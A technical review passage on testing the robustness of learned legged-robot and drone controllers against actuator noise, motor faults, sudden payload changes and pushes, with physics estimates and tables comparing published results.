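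In simulation, Tessler and colleagues trained controllers against each kind of adversary, then tested them with body masses not used in training and with random commands replacing some of the controller's own. On most of the simulated robots, both kinds of training beat a standard algorithm, even when nothing disturbed the robot. Training with corrupted commands therefore also helped with changes in mass, a different disturbance that affects the motion in a similar way. On a pole-balancing task, however, the controller trained with replaced commands did worse than the standard one. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the controller to learn the task, or that settings tuned on a one-legged hopping robot did not suit the pole. They also acknowledge that a single number α cannot cover every kind of worst case.

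### How fast the noise changes

Test reports often give the size of the noise as a standard deviation and leave out how long each random value lasts. Take a body of mass m = 12 kg, about as heavy as a small four-legged robot, and apply a random force with a standard deviation σ of 20 N for T = 0.5 seconds. If the software draws a new force every Δt seconds, each draw changes the velocity by a random amount with standard deviation σΔt/m. There are T/Δt independent draws, and their variances add, so the final spread in velocity is

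$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma\,\Delta t}{m}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\Delta t}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T\,\Delta t}}{m}$$

| A new force every | Spread in velocity after 0.5 s |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.04 m/s |
| 20 ms | 0.17 m/s |
| 100 ms | 0.37 m/s |
| 500 ms (one draw, held throughout) | 0.83 m/s |

All four rows describe "random force with a standard deviation of 20 N". Holding one draw throughout has five times the effect of drawing every 20 ms, because the 25 independent forces drawn at that interval largely cancel each other. The calculation leaves out the feet and the controller, which both resist the motion. It still shows that moving the same line of test code from a 50 Hz loop to a 1,000 Hz loop would reduce the effect of the force by a factor of more than four.

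Fast noise and slow drift also call for different responses. When each error is unrelated to the last, the controller cannot predict the next one, and a strong correction may arrive just as the error changes sign. Good damping and a steady gait are enough to handle this kind of noise. When the error lasts, the controller has to detect that one leg keeps falling short and compensate until the error stops. Training on fast independent noise does little to teach a network this. Under a slow drift, a controller trained that way may let small deviations build up until the robot reaches a posture it never encountered in training.

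A controller also needs some memory to detect a lasting error. Gravina and colleagues varied how many successive sensor readings their network received while it learned to cope with dead motors. Going from one reading to two helped most, and longer histories added little.

Bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise has no upper bound, so it eventually exceeds the largest disturbance that a safety guarantee assumes. A robot with twelve joints and 50 commands a second receives 12,000 random errors in 20 seconds, and the chance that at least one of them exceeds four standard deviations is slightly more than half. Testers have to cut the noise off at the assumed bound to check a guarantee, and they should say how far past the bound they go if they want to test beyond it.

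Published noise levels can also include an offset that is easy to miss. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of simulated robustness tests, suggests uniform disturbances in the range 0.2 to 0.8 for standard reinforcement learning. If every draw falls in that range, the disturbance has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.17. The test then measures resistance to a constant push more than resistance to noise.

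### Noise tests in safe-control-gym

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is free simulation software that makes these choices explicit. It simulates a cart that balances a pole and simplified drones that move in one or two dimensions. The tester uses a configuration file to set whether a disturbance is white noise (independent at every time step), a step change that persists, or a brief impulse. Any of these can be applied to the commands or to the sensor readings. The software can also apply outside forces to the robot and randomise its mass, dimensions and starting state.

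At every time step i, the software checks each safety limit j, written as

$$c^{j}(x_i, u_i) \le 0$$

and reports the result along with the robot's state. A tester can therefore compute the share of time a controller spends in violation under each disturbance, even if the robot never falls. Yuan and colleagues' own comparison of violations varied the amount of training data, though, and not the disturbance.

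Several controllers were compared on balancing a pole on a cart, under white noise on the commands and under a change in the pole's length. One of them, RAP, had trained against a group of adversaries that disturbed its commands, and it coped well with the noise but less well with the changed pole. Controllers that used a mathematical model of the cart were less sensitive to the pole's length, but no better than the learned ones under noise. Robustness to disturbed commands did not carry over to a physical change in the system here, in contrast to most of Tessler and colleagues' results.

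*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) uses the same software to compare four controllers on the cart. Two were trained with the standard algorithms PPO and SAC, and two with RARL and RAP, which train a controller against adversaries. For the main tests, the controllers trained without preset noise, and each score is the average of 25 runs of up to 250 steps.

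How well the controllers coped depended partly on how long a force lasted. All four handled white noise on the commands, including in an example with a standard deviation of 4 N. A constant force was much harder to handle. At 4.5 N, SAC lost the pole while PPO kept it up, and PPO's score dropped only above 5 N. The controllers could withstand much larger forces that lasted only two steps. PPO was the most robust overall, and the adversarially trained controllers had no general advantage. Glossop added white noise to the commands while training PPO and RAP, but this did not generally improve their performance under noisy commands.

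Glossop averaged the reward in a way that depended on run length, a flaw that anyone copying the design would repeat. SAC sometimes scored higher under large disturbances because it failed sooner. She did not evaluate constraint violations. Counting falls and violations separately would have shown those early failures directly.

### Searching for harmful torque errors

Random draws can also miss the combination of errors that does the most damage. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, searched for such combinations in simulation. They multiplied the command to each joint i by a fixed factor:

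$$\tilde a_i = (1+\delta_i)\,a_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The factors stay the same throughout a walk, as they would with a badly modelled or damaged motor. The search needs no access to the network. It tries a set of factors, simulates 100 walks and keeps the set if the average reward falls. The most effective method was differential evolution, which repeatedly combines the most harmful sets found so far.

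For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, rewards fell sharply once the search could change torques by 30% or more. At 50%, the worst set of changes strongly altered the six joints of three legs and barely affected the joints of the fourth. It increased the torque in the leg that did most of the walking, which pushed the body up and tipped it over. Random testing would rarely find such a set. If the damage requires the factors for all six joints to lie within the most harmful tenth of their ranges, only one random draw in a million would cause it.

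The same search found nothing that harmed Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 joints. Otomo and colleagues conclude that it is robust, perhaps because it fell often in training and learned to avoid falling. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, since a failed search does not prove that no harmful combination exists, and 17 joints allow far more combinations than eight.

### Weak and dead motors

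Researchers have since moved from abstract torque errors to specific faults, and in 2026 they tested some of these on real robots. Gravina and colleagues trained Kyon's controller with one randomly chosen joint failing at a random moment. The failed joint kept 25% of its torque at first, and the training program lowered this towards zero as the robot improved. In simulated tests where a random motor failed after five seconds, knee failures were generally the hardest to handle. The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power.

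The researchers imposed that fault by scaling the torque in software, as they had in training, and they don't report the number of trials. The test shows that a practised skill can transfer to a heavy machine, but it provides little evidence about faults the training left out. A harder test of novelty used a second simulator, where the controller and the motor software ran as separate programs and exchanged messages without a shared clock. Training had not accounted for this irregular timing. The controller still climbed stairs of a new shape and walked on ramps of up to 13 degrees with a dead motor, but the researchers report no success rates for these runs.

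Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, ran a real Unitree Go2 over cluttered ground with both hind legs disabled, and also on three legs. One network diagnoses which legs have failed, then activates the part of the controller specialised for that case. This did better in simulation than a single network of similar size. But the diagnosis has to come from a fixed list of faults, so a jammed joint would be mislabelled if it were not on the list. *FT-WBC* (2026), which extends fault-tolerant control to walking robots with arms, notes that even the broader earlier studies cover "predefined fault settings".

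The simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues are more useful for judging how controllers handle a fault they were not trained for, because they include controllers trained without weak joints. Other controllers were trained with weak joints, and some of these also received a running estimate of each joint's remaining strength. The tests set the weakened joints to 70%, 50%, 30% or 0% of normal strength.

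| Task with weakened joints | No practice | Practice only | Practice and strength estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 walking on flat ground (reward) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, a two-legged robot, on flat ground (reward) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Training with faults alone helped a little with walking and not at all with stacking. Controllers improved much more when they could also identify the weak joint. But the full method did not beat the controller trained without faults in about 16% of the fault combinations on Cassie. In most of the tests, the fault stayed constant throughout each run. Zhang and colleagues leave jammed joints, delays, changing faults and real hardware to future work.

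### When noise can stand in for an unknown fault

Actuator noise is a fair test of unanticipated disturbances only if the controller did not encounter it in another form during training. PPO's exploration already adds fast random noise, so a test with similar noise partly measures how the controller handles a disturbance it has practised with. Slowly drifting noise can also be familiar. For example, Tessler and colleagues let some of their controllers explore with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random value stays close to the one before. Some developers also deliberately inject random torques during training.

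Randomising motor settings during training can also prepare a controller for a fault that is later tested as new. Gravina and colleagues varied the stiffness of Kyon's position loops between 80% and 120% of normal, and the damping by a smaller amount. A motor that delivers 85% of its torque behaves much like a loop with 85% of its stiffness. Even if the controller had not been trained with dead motors, its training would still have covered slightly weak ones.

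The tester also has to keep the noise hidden from the controller. Many networks receive their own previous command as an input. If the software supplies the noisy command instead, that input reveals the error directly, which would not happen with a real motor fault. The tester should also add the noise after any safety filter, which Ju and colleagues probably did not do in their tests.

If a controller was trained only with fast independent noise, a constant torque offset on one joint is a better test than stronger noise of the same kind. The offset approximates unexpected friction or a badly calibrated motor reasonably well. Random noise of any strength cannot simulate a dead or jammed joint, because the robot can still use all its legs. After a knee failure, Kyon often switched to walking on three legs, and a controller could pass every noise test without having learned to do that.

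## Sudden changes of payload

A payload changes the force a robot needs to move. Researchers use "payload robustness" for three different tests. In the first, the robot carries an unfamiliar load that stays the same throughout. In the second, the load moves as the robot carries it, such as liquid sloshing in a tank or a box sliding on a tray. In the third, the load is added or removed while the robot is walking.

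Domain randomisation usually prepares a controller only for a constant load. The training program draws a mass at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. *LocoWM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added between −1 and 2 kg to each simulated robot only once, when the program started. A controller trained this way practises with many masses, but the mass never changes while it is walking. If it infers the load from recent motion, evidence from half a second ago is always still valid during training. A moving load also has its own position and velocity, which a fixed extra mass does not. Widening the range of masses does not add moving loads or sudden changes to the training.

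### Constant loads

Robots with learned controllers can often carry much more than they did in training. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reported that a real four-legged robot kept its speed and heading while carrying a load of 22.7% of its weight, which training had never simulated.

In *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested much larger payloads in simulation on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. They varied the payload between −1 and 2 kg in training and between 1 and 20 kg in the test. The robot had to walk forward at 1 m/s for 200 control steps on smooth slopes, on rough slopes, up stairs and down stairs. The researchers ran each setting 100 times on the slopes and 1,000 times on the stairs.

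On both kinds of slope, the success rate was 100% for every load up to 9 kg, more than four times the heaviest load in training. The controllers' results differed under heavier loads, and the new method did best on all four terrains, though the researchers give those results only as curves. Their method gives the network a prediction of the next sensor readings and the commands of a second controller trained without disturbances. Some simplified versions looked about as good as the full method within the trained range and fell behind only under loads outside it, so testing only within that range would have missed the difference.

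Each load in the sweep stayed on for the whole run, so the results don't show how the controller handles sudden changes. The runs were short, about four seconds if the controller issued the usual 50 commands a second. On the real A1, the researchers tested a 3 kg load, just 1 kg above the trained range.

The position of a load matters as well as its mass. If a 12 kg robot carries 5 kg at a point 10 cm left of its centre, the combined centre of mass moves left by 5 × 10/17, or about 2.9 cm, and the left legs carry more of the weight. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) strapped 2.5 kg to one side of a real Lite3, a small four-legged robot. Under a plain PPO controller, the robot leaned towards the load and veered off course. In *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025), a robot with a 2.5 kg side load similarly drifted left when the researchers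 switched off the adaptive part of its controller.

The load's position can also change how two controllers compare. *TACT-ful* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid with 20 kg at the pelvis, and the new controller succeeded in about 37% of runs, against 35% for the baseline. With 10 kg at the wrist, the new controller succeeded in 65% and the baseline in 50%. Training had included forces on the outstretched arms, so the wrist load was closer to what the controller had been trained on.

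### Loads that move

Dao, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Real Learning for Bipedal Locomotion Under Unsensed Dynamic Loads*, tested the two-legged robot Cassie with several moving loads and no sensors to measure them. In simulation, they ran 5,000 sequences of changing speed and direction commands for each load. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot did not fall.

| Load | Trained without loads | Trained on this load | Trained on all loads |
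|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Loose 5 kg box on a tray | 53.6% | 71.1% | 91.0% |
| Cart pulled on ropes | 99.98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Pole with a 5 kg weight swinging from each end | 0.14% | 95.8% | 83.4% |
| Water, modelled as a weight on springs | 97.5% | 97.6% | 99.98% |

The controller trained without any of these loads hardly ever fell with the cart but nearly always fell with the swinging weights. Timing may explain part of the difference. A weight on a 25 cm cord swings about once a second, which matches Cassie's stepping cycle at low speed, so each step could add to the swing. The cart made the robot steadier. With it, the controller withstood pushes from the side and other directions averaging 209 N, compared with 169 N without a load.

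Training with moving loads helped greatly in simulation but transferred less well to the real Cassie. The controller trained on the swinging weights reached 2.5 m/s in simulation but only 0.8 m/s on the robot. The controller trained from scratch on all the loads fell when the real robot carried the weights, while a version that had first learned to walk without loads kept walking. Hanging loads can also cause trouble for drones. In *FLARE* (2025), a flight controller trained without a hanging load failed to carry one.

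More recent work focuses on keeping loose objects on board. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a robot with two stacked boxes and tested the real robot with two and three. The average success rate was 85.0%, compared with 67.5% for an earlier method, but the 85.0% combines results for the two-box stack used in training with results for the new three-box stack.

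LocoWM adds pushes to the task. The robot, a Unitree Go2-W with wheels on its four legs, carries an unsecured object on a 30 by 20 cm platform. One network drives the robot, another forecasts the platform's tilt and acceleration over the next tenth of a second, and a third corrects the commands to keep the object in place. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues pushed the trunk from many directions as the robot drove at 0.5 m/s. Their method kept the object on board more often than the alternatives at every force tested, and all the methods worked better against sideways pushes than against pushes from the front or back. Zhao and colleagues show these results as curves and maps but don't state the percentages.

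They do give figures for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid holding a tray with a loose cylinder on it:

| Test | Walking controller alone | Earlier correction method | LocoWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 52.7% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| Push on the robot | 12.5% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| Push on the cylinder | 44.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |

Each push lasted a tenth of a second. A run succeeded only if the cylinder stayed above 0.7 m and tilted less than about 40 degrees throughout. Correcting the commands helped greatly, while forecasting added two or three percentage points to the earlier method's success rate.

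Losing the load counts as failure in these tests, so they don't measure how well the robot recovers afterwards. Training can also leave out recovery. Dao and colleagues ended an episode whenever the box fell off Cassie's tray, so the controllers learned to keep the box but got no practice at continuing to walk after losing it. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026), which trains a robot to respond to forces on a loose load, assumes the load stays on and lists losing the load as a limitation.

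### What happens when a load drops off

Suppose a 12 kg robot carries 5 kg. To hold up both, its legs push against the ground with an average force of

$$F = (12+5)\times 9.81 \approx 167\ \text{N}$$

When the load drops off, the robot needs only 118 N, but its legs are still pushing with 167 N. The remaining 49 N accelerates the body upwards at

$$a = \frac{49}{12} \approx 4.1\ \text{m/s}^2$$

If the controller takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the body is by then moving upwards at about 0.4 m/s and has risen 2 cm. Adding the same load produces a gentler disturbance, because the unbalanced 49 N then has to move 17 kg. The body accelerates downwards at 2.9 m/s². (A weight that falls onto the robot from a height also delivers an impact, like a push.)

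The joints' position loops soften the effect of the drop in load before the network reacts, because the joint torque falls as the legs straighten. If the load had pressed the trunk down by 2 cm, the legs would act like a spring with a stiffness of 49/0.02 = 2,450 N/m. Without damping or any change in the network's output, the body would reach a speed of at most 0.29 m/s.

An upward speed of 0.4 m/s is smaller than the changes of up to 1 m/s that Xiao and colleagues made to the trunk's velocity in training, but those changes were only horizontal. To stop the rise within another 0.1 seconds, the robot has to reduce the force on the ground to about 69 N, 42% below its weight. Its feet lose grip in the same proportion, so a robot that is turning or walking on a slope may slip.

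If the load was off-centre, the robot also starts to roll. With the 5 kg placed 10 cm to the left, the left legs were supplying an extra turning moment of 49 N × 0.1 m = 4.9 N·m, which tips the body to the right after the release. If the roll inertia is 0.2 kg·m², which is plausible for a robot this size, and the position loops don't resist, the body would be turning at about 2.5 radians per second after 0.1 seconds and would have tilted by 7 degrees.

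### Estimates that are out of date

Some controllers estimate the load from recent motion and adjust their gait to it. After a sudden change, the estimate is wrong until enough new readings replace the old ones. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses the last 20 readings, which cover 0.4 seconds. A tenth of a second after the robot drops its load, 15 of the readings are still from before the drop. While the estimate is wrong, a controller that relies on it may keep pushing as if the robot still carried the load.

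In simulated examples from Li and colleagues, the estimate reached the correct value within 0.4 seconds of an added load. The estimating network was trained on recordings in which each robot's body stayed the same, so its training data apparently never mixed readings from before and after a change. With a longer history, the network would receive mixed readings for longer after each change. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on unchanging bodies peaked at around 50 readings, or one second, but they chose 20 as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency.

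CARO estimates unexplained torque at each joint instead of the mass. Its disturbance observer compares the robot's motion with a simplified physical model and passes the difference to the network. The estimate $\hat r$ follows the true difference r according to

$$\dot{\hat r} = L\,(r-\hat r)$$

With the published setting L = 2 per second, the estimate captures only 18% of a sudden change after 0.1 seconds and 63% after half a second. Raising L would speed up the estimate but also amplify sensor noise. The first response to a drop must therefore come mainly from the position loops and from the network's direct readings of tilt and joint motion.

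### Changing the load during a run

The closest published test to a legged robot suddenly dropping its payload appears to be one by Yang and colleagues, although they added mass instead of removing it. They had 100 simulated robots walk on flat ground at 0.8 m/s and, after three seconds, doubled the trunk's mass from 5.6 to 11.2 kg. In training, they had added no more than 3 kg and, as far as the listed settings show, had kept the mass constant within each episode.

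The test compared CARO with plain PPO, with RMA (a method that infers the robot's condition from its last 25 readings) and with RL2AC, which adds a conventional adaptive controller. CARO's average speed error rose from about 0.08 to 0.09 m/s, while plain PPO's rose from 0.075 to 0.125 m/s. RMA's average error stayed near 0.09 m/s, but its speed dropped most just after the payload changed and varied most between runs. An out-of-date estimate of the robot's condition would produce this pattern, though the test does not isolate the cause.

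The same controllers also carried constant loads on five kinds of ground. With the trunk at 2.5 times its normal mass, CARO succeeded in 87.4% of runs and RMA in 84.6%. This comparison did not show the difference in their first response that appeared when the load changed suddenly. Yang and colleagues report tracking errors for the sudden change but no count of falls, so it is unclear how often that difference would matter.

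Removing the 5.6 kg load would be a harder test. The robot weighs 11.2 kg without it, so the unbalanced force would accelerate the robot at 4.9 m/s², compared with 3.3 m/s² when the load arrives. The simulated arrival may also have been gentler than a real one. Simulators normally keep a body's velocity when its mass changes, so the load would have arrived already moving at walking speed. If a person standing still placed a 5.6 kg box on the robot, sharing momentum with the box would slow the robot from 0.8 to about 0.53 m/s.

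Drones routinely drop loads, but few learned controllers seem to have been tested on an unexpected release. *Adaptive Controllers for Quadrotors Carrying Unknown Payloads* (2021) described drones that release fire-extinguishing material at different floors of a building, and proposed adaptive controllers designed by engineers for such changes. *Learning to Throw* (2026) trains a drone to throw a load hanging from a cable, and notes that the earlier learned methods it reviews did not address release. Its controller practises planned releases in simulation, so the paper does not test unexpected ones.

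A robot arm's payload changes during every lift, because the arm bears an object's weight only once the object leaves the table. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) doubled the mass of a cube that a simulated Franka arm had to grasp and raise, and ran 1,000 episodes with each controller. The unmodified controller succeeded every time with the normal cube and 72.4% of the time with the heavy one.

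TRIAGE adds five networks that predict the arm's next readings. When their average prediction differs too much from the actual readings, it reduces the commands by 30%. A separate check looks for faulty sensor readings and corrects those instead. TRIAGE raised success with the heavy cube to 84.2%. Reducing every command gave 78.3%, and applying both corrections whenever either check raised an alarm gave 70.1%, slightly worse than leaving the controller alone. The sensor correction uses the simulator's noiseless state, which a real arm does not have, but this correction was rarely active in the test. Kumar and colleagues describe no change of mass during a lift, so the results don't show what the arm would do if the cube slipped from its grip.

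A tester can separate the effect of suddenly losing a load from the effect of carrying it with three sets of runs: one with a 5 kg load throughout, one with no load, and one in which the robot loses the 5 kg partway. If the robot stays upright in both constant conditions but falls after the release, the change itself is the likely cause. The latch has to open cleanly, because a load that slides off also pushes the robot sideways. As with pushes, the tester should vary the moment of release within the stride.

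## Pushes and kicks

Unlike a payload, a push or kick gives the robot momentum directly, and the robot often has to take a step to get rid of it. The impulse J measures how much momentum a push delivers:

$$J = F\,\Delta t = m\,\Delta v$$

A push changes a robot's velocity by Δv = FΔt/m, where F is the force, Δt is the time it acts and m is the robot's mass. A force of 300 N acting for 0.1 s delivers an impulse of 30 newton-seconds (N·s), which changes the velocity of a 35 kg humanoid by 0.86 m/s and that of a 64.5 kg humanoid by 0.47 m/s.

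### Where the robot has to step

Engineers often model a walking robot as a single mass that stays at a constant height z and balances on a weightless leg. In this model, the capture point ξ is the place where the robot must put its foot for the mass to come to rest above it:

$$\xi = x + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/z}}$$

Here x and v are the position and velocity of the centre of mass, z is its height, and g is gravitational acceleration. Stepping to the capture point is a classical method of humanoid recovery (Liu, *RecoverFormer*, 2026). For a robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 m, √(g/z) is 3.74 per second. A push of 30 N·s changes the 35 kg humanoid's velocity by 0.86 m/s, which moves the capture point by 0.86/3.74 = 0.23 m.

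The robot can correct a smaller shift without stepping. By pressing down with its toes, it moves the centre of pressure p, the point under the foot where the floor's support effectively acts. But p cannot leave the foot. If the toes reach 12 cm ahead of the centre of mass, a capture point at 23 cm is out of reach, and it keeps moving away until the robot steps:

$$\xi(t) = p + (\xi_0 - p)\,e^{t\sqrt{g/z}}$$

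The same push can require a step more than twice as long depending on when in the stride it comes, because the distance between ξ and p doubles every 0.19 seconds. If the swinging foot is about to land and comes down 0.1 seconds after the push, it has to land 28 cm ahead. If the robot has just lifted the foot and needs 0.4 seconds to put it down, it has to land 61 cm ahead.

Duration matters even when the impulse stays the same. A force of 60 N for half a second also delivers 30 N·s. To hold still against a steady force at the height of its centre of mass, the robot has to move its centre of pressure by Fz/(mg). For 60 N this is 12 cm, which is just within the toes, so a robot that reacts quickly may not need to step at all. For 300 N it is 61 cm, far beyond the foot.

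Sideways pushes are often harder to resist because feet are longer than they are wide. The hip motors can also be weaker in that direction. For the Booster T1 humanoid, *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets the hip torque limit at 45 N·m for swinging the leg forwards and 25 N·m for swinging it sideways. If the push is towards the standing leg, the other leg has to cross over to stop the fall and may hit the standing leg.

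The height of the blow affects how much it turns the robot. If the 30 N·s push lands 30 cm above the centre of mass, it also delivers a turning impulse of 30 × 0.3 = 9 N·m·s. A uniform rod with the mass and height of a 1.27 m humanoid has a rotational inertia of about 4.7 kg·m², so without support from the feet the body would start tipping at 1.9 radians (110 degrees) per second. A kick the same distance below the centre of mass would turn the robot the other way. The capture-point formula leaves out this rotation, so it gives only a first estimate of the step.

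### Simulated pushes and real kicks

Most training programs simulate a push by changing the velocity of the robot's trunk between one time step and the next. Changing the velocity directly takes little computation, and the programmer knows the exact size of every push. *Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates kicks and pushes as sudden changes of velocity or as forces that act over time. Chen and colleagues also train with sudden horizontal changes of velocity.

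Unless the program also adjusts the joint speeds, a jump in velocity gives every part of the robot the same extra velocity, including the foot planted on the floor. The foot then skids until friction stops it. A real kick delivers its momentum at one point, and the momentum spreads through the joints while the planted foot grips the floor. The kick turns the trunk as well as moving it, and its force depends partly on how the robot yields.

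Simulating a force on one part of the body brings the test closer to a real kick. However, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* that simulated forces often keep pointing in the same direction while the body turns, and that they follow idealised patterns such as a single spike or a regular pulse.

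These differences affect which disturbances are new to a controller. A controller trained only on horizontal jumps in velocity has practised stopping its forward motion, but a kick to the shoulder also tips and twists it. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds random velocity jumps of up to 5 m/s forwards or backwards and up to 4 radians per second about the vertical axis, so its training includes some twisting, but its pushes don't directly start the robot tipping.

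The rules for ending a training episode can also limit practice. *Booster Gym* ends an episode if the trunk moves too fast or drops too low, so a push that drives the trunk past the speed threshold ends the episode before the controller can practise recovering.

### Test rigs

Researchers have tested real robots by pushing them by hand, kicking them, dragging them with ropes, poking them with hockey sticks and throwing yoga balls at them. Weng and colleagues argue that these methods are neither repeatable nor fair. A person varies the force from one kick to the next and may unconsciously kick one robot more gently than another. Without a force sensor, researchers can't correct for these differences afterwards.

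A swinging ball is more repeatable than a person's push or kick because the tester controls its mass and release height. Its speed at the bottom of the swing is √(2gh), where h is the height of the drop. Gravity limits this speed, and it is hard to time the swing to hit a walking robot. A falling weight, which van Marum and colleagues use in their benchmark, gives the tester the same control over mass and height.

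The impulse that reaches the robot is harder to know than the momentum of the ball. Chen and colleagues released a 10 kg ball from a height of 1.3 m to strike a real Booster T1 and estimated the impulse at up to about 50 N·s. The ball arrives at 5.05 m/s, so this figure equals its entire momentum. How much of it the robot receives depends on the bounce:

$$J = (1+e)\,\frac{m_b\,m_r}{m_b+m_r}\,v$$

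m_b and m_r are the masses of the ball and the robot, and e is 0 if they move together after the impact and 1 if the ball rebounds without losing energy. For a free robot of 30 kg, J lies between 38 and 76 N·s. The estimate of 50 N·s is plausible, but testers would have to measure the ball's speed after the impact to confirm it. Chen and colleagues show the robot recovering without falling but don't report the number of trials or the success rate.

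A linear impactor drives a heavy ram along a straight line, usually with compressed air. Safety engineers use it to strike crash-test dummies and hockey helmets. The ram doesn't rely on gravity, so the tester can set the speed and height independently and place the robot in open space with room to stumble.

### Thirty-six hits on Digit

In 2023, Weng and colleagues tested Digit, a two-legged humanoid from Agility Robotics, with a linear impactor. They describe the study as the first attempt to develop suitable equipment for this kind of test on legged robots. The impactor's 6.4 kg ram struck the front of the robot 99 cm above the floor while the robot stepped in place. Foam on both contact surfaces protected the robot, and a loose tether to an overhead rail kept it from hitting the ground. The team used an operator's observations and the recorded motion to judge whether it would have fallen.

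The researchers compared three controllers on the same robot. The first used engineered models throughout. The second combined a planner trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional controller that carried out its plans. The third was an earlier version of Agility's own controller, whose design is not public. For each controller, they started at an air pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch and gradually raised it to as much as 95, stopping early if the robot fell twice in a row.

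The researchers judged that the controller built on engineered models did best. It withstood a hit with a momentum of 26.4 N·s, close to the average of 26.5 N·s reported for straight punches by Olympic boxers, though the researchers caution that the striking surfaces were not comparable.

Harder hits did not always have worse results. With the partly learned controller, Digit recovered from a hit at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s. This difference of 0.002 m/s (0.013 N·s in momentum) is much smaller than the impactor's variation of up to 0.1 m/s, so the two hits were effectively identical. With Agility's controller, Digit fell at 3.89 and 4.26 m/s but stayed up at 4.23 m/s.

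Leg position at impact probably explains some of this. Weng and colleagues recorded the stepping phase at each impact but did not control it, because they consider it unfair to test every controller at one chosen phase. Spreading the hits evenly over the stride would also be fair, but 36 hits on three controllers were too few to do that.

Because of these reversals, the hardest hit a controller survives is also a poor way to score it. Agility's controller would rank above the one the researchers judged best, because it survived a hit at 4.23 m/s, which corresponds to 27.1 N·s. But it also fell after a weaker hit of 24.9 N·s. Testers need to repeat hits at each level to estimate the chance of a fall.

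The rule of stopping after two consecutive falls protected an expensive robot, but it also made the strongest hits a controller received depend partly on luck. A controller that has a 70% chance of surviving each hit, independently of the others, has about an even chance of falling twice in a row somewhere in a series of ten. Because of this rule, the partly learned controller received only nine hits, compared with 13 and 14 for the others.

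Weng and colleagues also found that force is an unfair way to set the strength of a hit. The ram slowed more quickly against Agility's controller than against the one built on engineered models, especially at high speed. A hit of 26.4 N·s averages about 530 N if it lasts 0.05 seconds and 1,060 N if it lasts half as long. The robot's movement helps determine how long the hit lasts, so the tester cannot set the force in advance. The researchers therefore specify the ram's momentum at impact.

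Specifying a push by the ram's momentum at impact solves most of this problem, but the robot's response still affects the impulse delivered. A ram that hits with 26.4 N·s of momentum delivers 26.4 N·s if it stops and 29.6 N·s if it bounces back at 0.5 m/s. The impactor records the ram's speed throughout, so testers could report both the momentum they set and the impulse the robot received.

### Recent push-recovery scores

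Researchers have since published higher figures for newer humanoids, but mostly from simulation and under different rules. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to keep its momentum and foot forces close to those of computed reference motions. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one controller to reproduce many different movements on uneven ground using a depth camera. Both teams used the Unitree G1, as did Liu. Fu and colleagues used Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid 1.70 m tall weighing 64.5 kg.

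| Source and controller | Push | Impulse | What counts as success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, RecoverFormer | Simulated force on the torso for 0.1 s | 5–30 N·s | Tilt stays below 45° and the robot stands steadily within 10 s | 100% at 5 and 10 N·s, 68% at 30 N·s |
| Lee and colleagues, ADP | Simulated jump in velocity | 99 N·s | No fall | 91.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, P-BFM | Simulated force on the pelvis for 0.2 s | 10–40 N·s | Heading and speed return to within set errors in 5 s and stay there | 41.2% on movements from training, 61.4% on new ones |
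| Chen and colleagues, Booster Lab | Real 10 kg ball | Up to about 50 N·s | No fall | No rate given |
| Fu and colleagues, ReLoco | Simulated force on the torso for 0.3 s | 480–600 N·s | The robot gets up after falling and resumes its commanded speed | 97.0% |

ReLoco and RecoverFormer cannot be ranked by impulse, because their tests measure different things. Fu and colleagues pushed Tiangong with 600 N·s, about twenty times the impulse used for RecoverFormer. That push changes the robot's velocity by 9.3 m/s, and was meant to knock it down so that they could measure how well it gets up again. In RecoverFormer's test, the robot fails as soon as it tilts past 45 degrees.

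RecoverFormer and ADP control the same model of robot. ADP survives more than three times the impulse with a higher success rate, but the two were tested with different pushes. ADP's pushes were instantaneous jumps in velocity that added no rotation, in four directions, while RecoverFormer's were forces applied to the torso, in eight directions. Each controller would have to be tested with the other's pushes to show which is more robust.

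Liu's results fit the capture point calculation. The success rate was 100% for pushes of 5 and 10 N·s, which move the capture point by up to 8 cm, and fell to 85% at 15 N·s, which moves it by 11 cm. A robot of this size has to start stepping at roughly that distance. Liu reports that the robot absorbed weak pushes by adjusting its posture and took several steps after strong ones.

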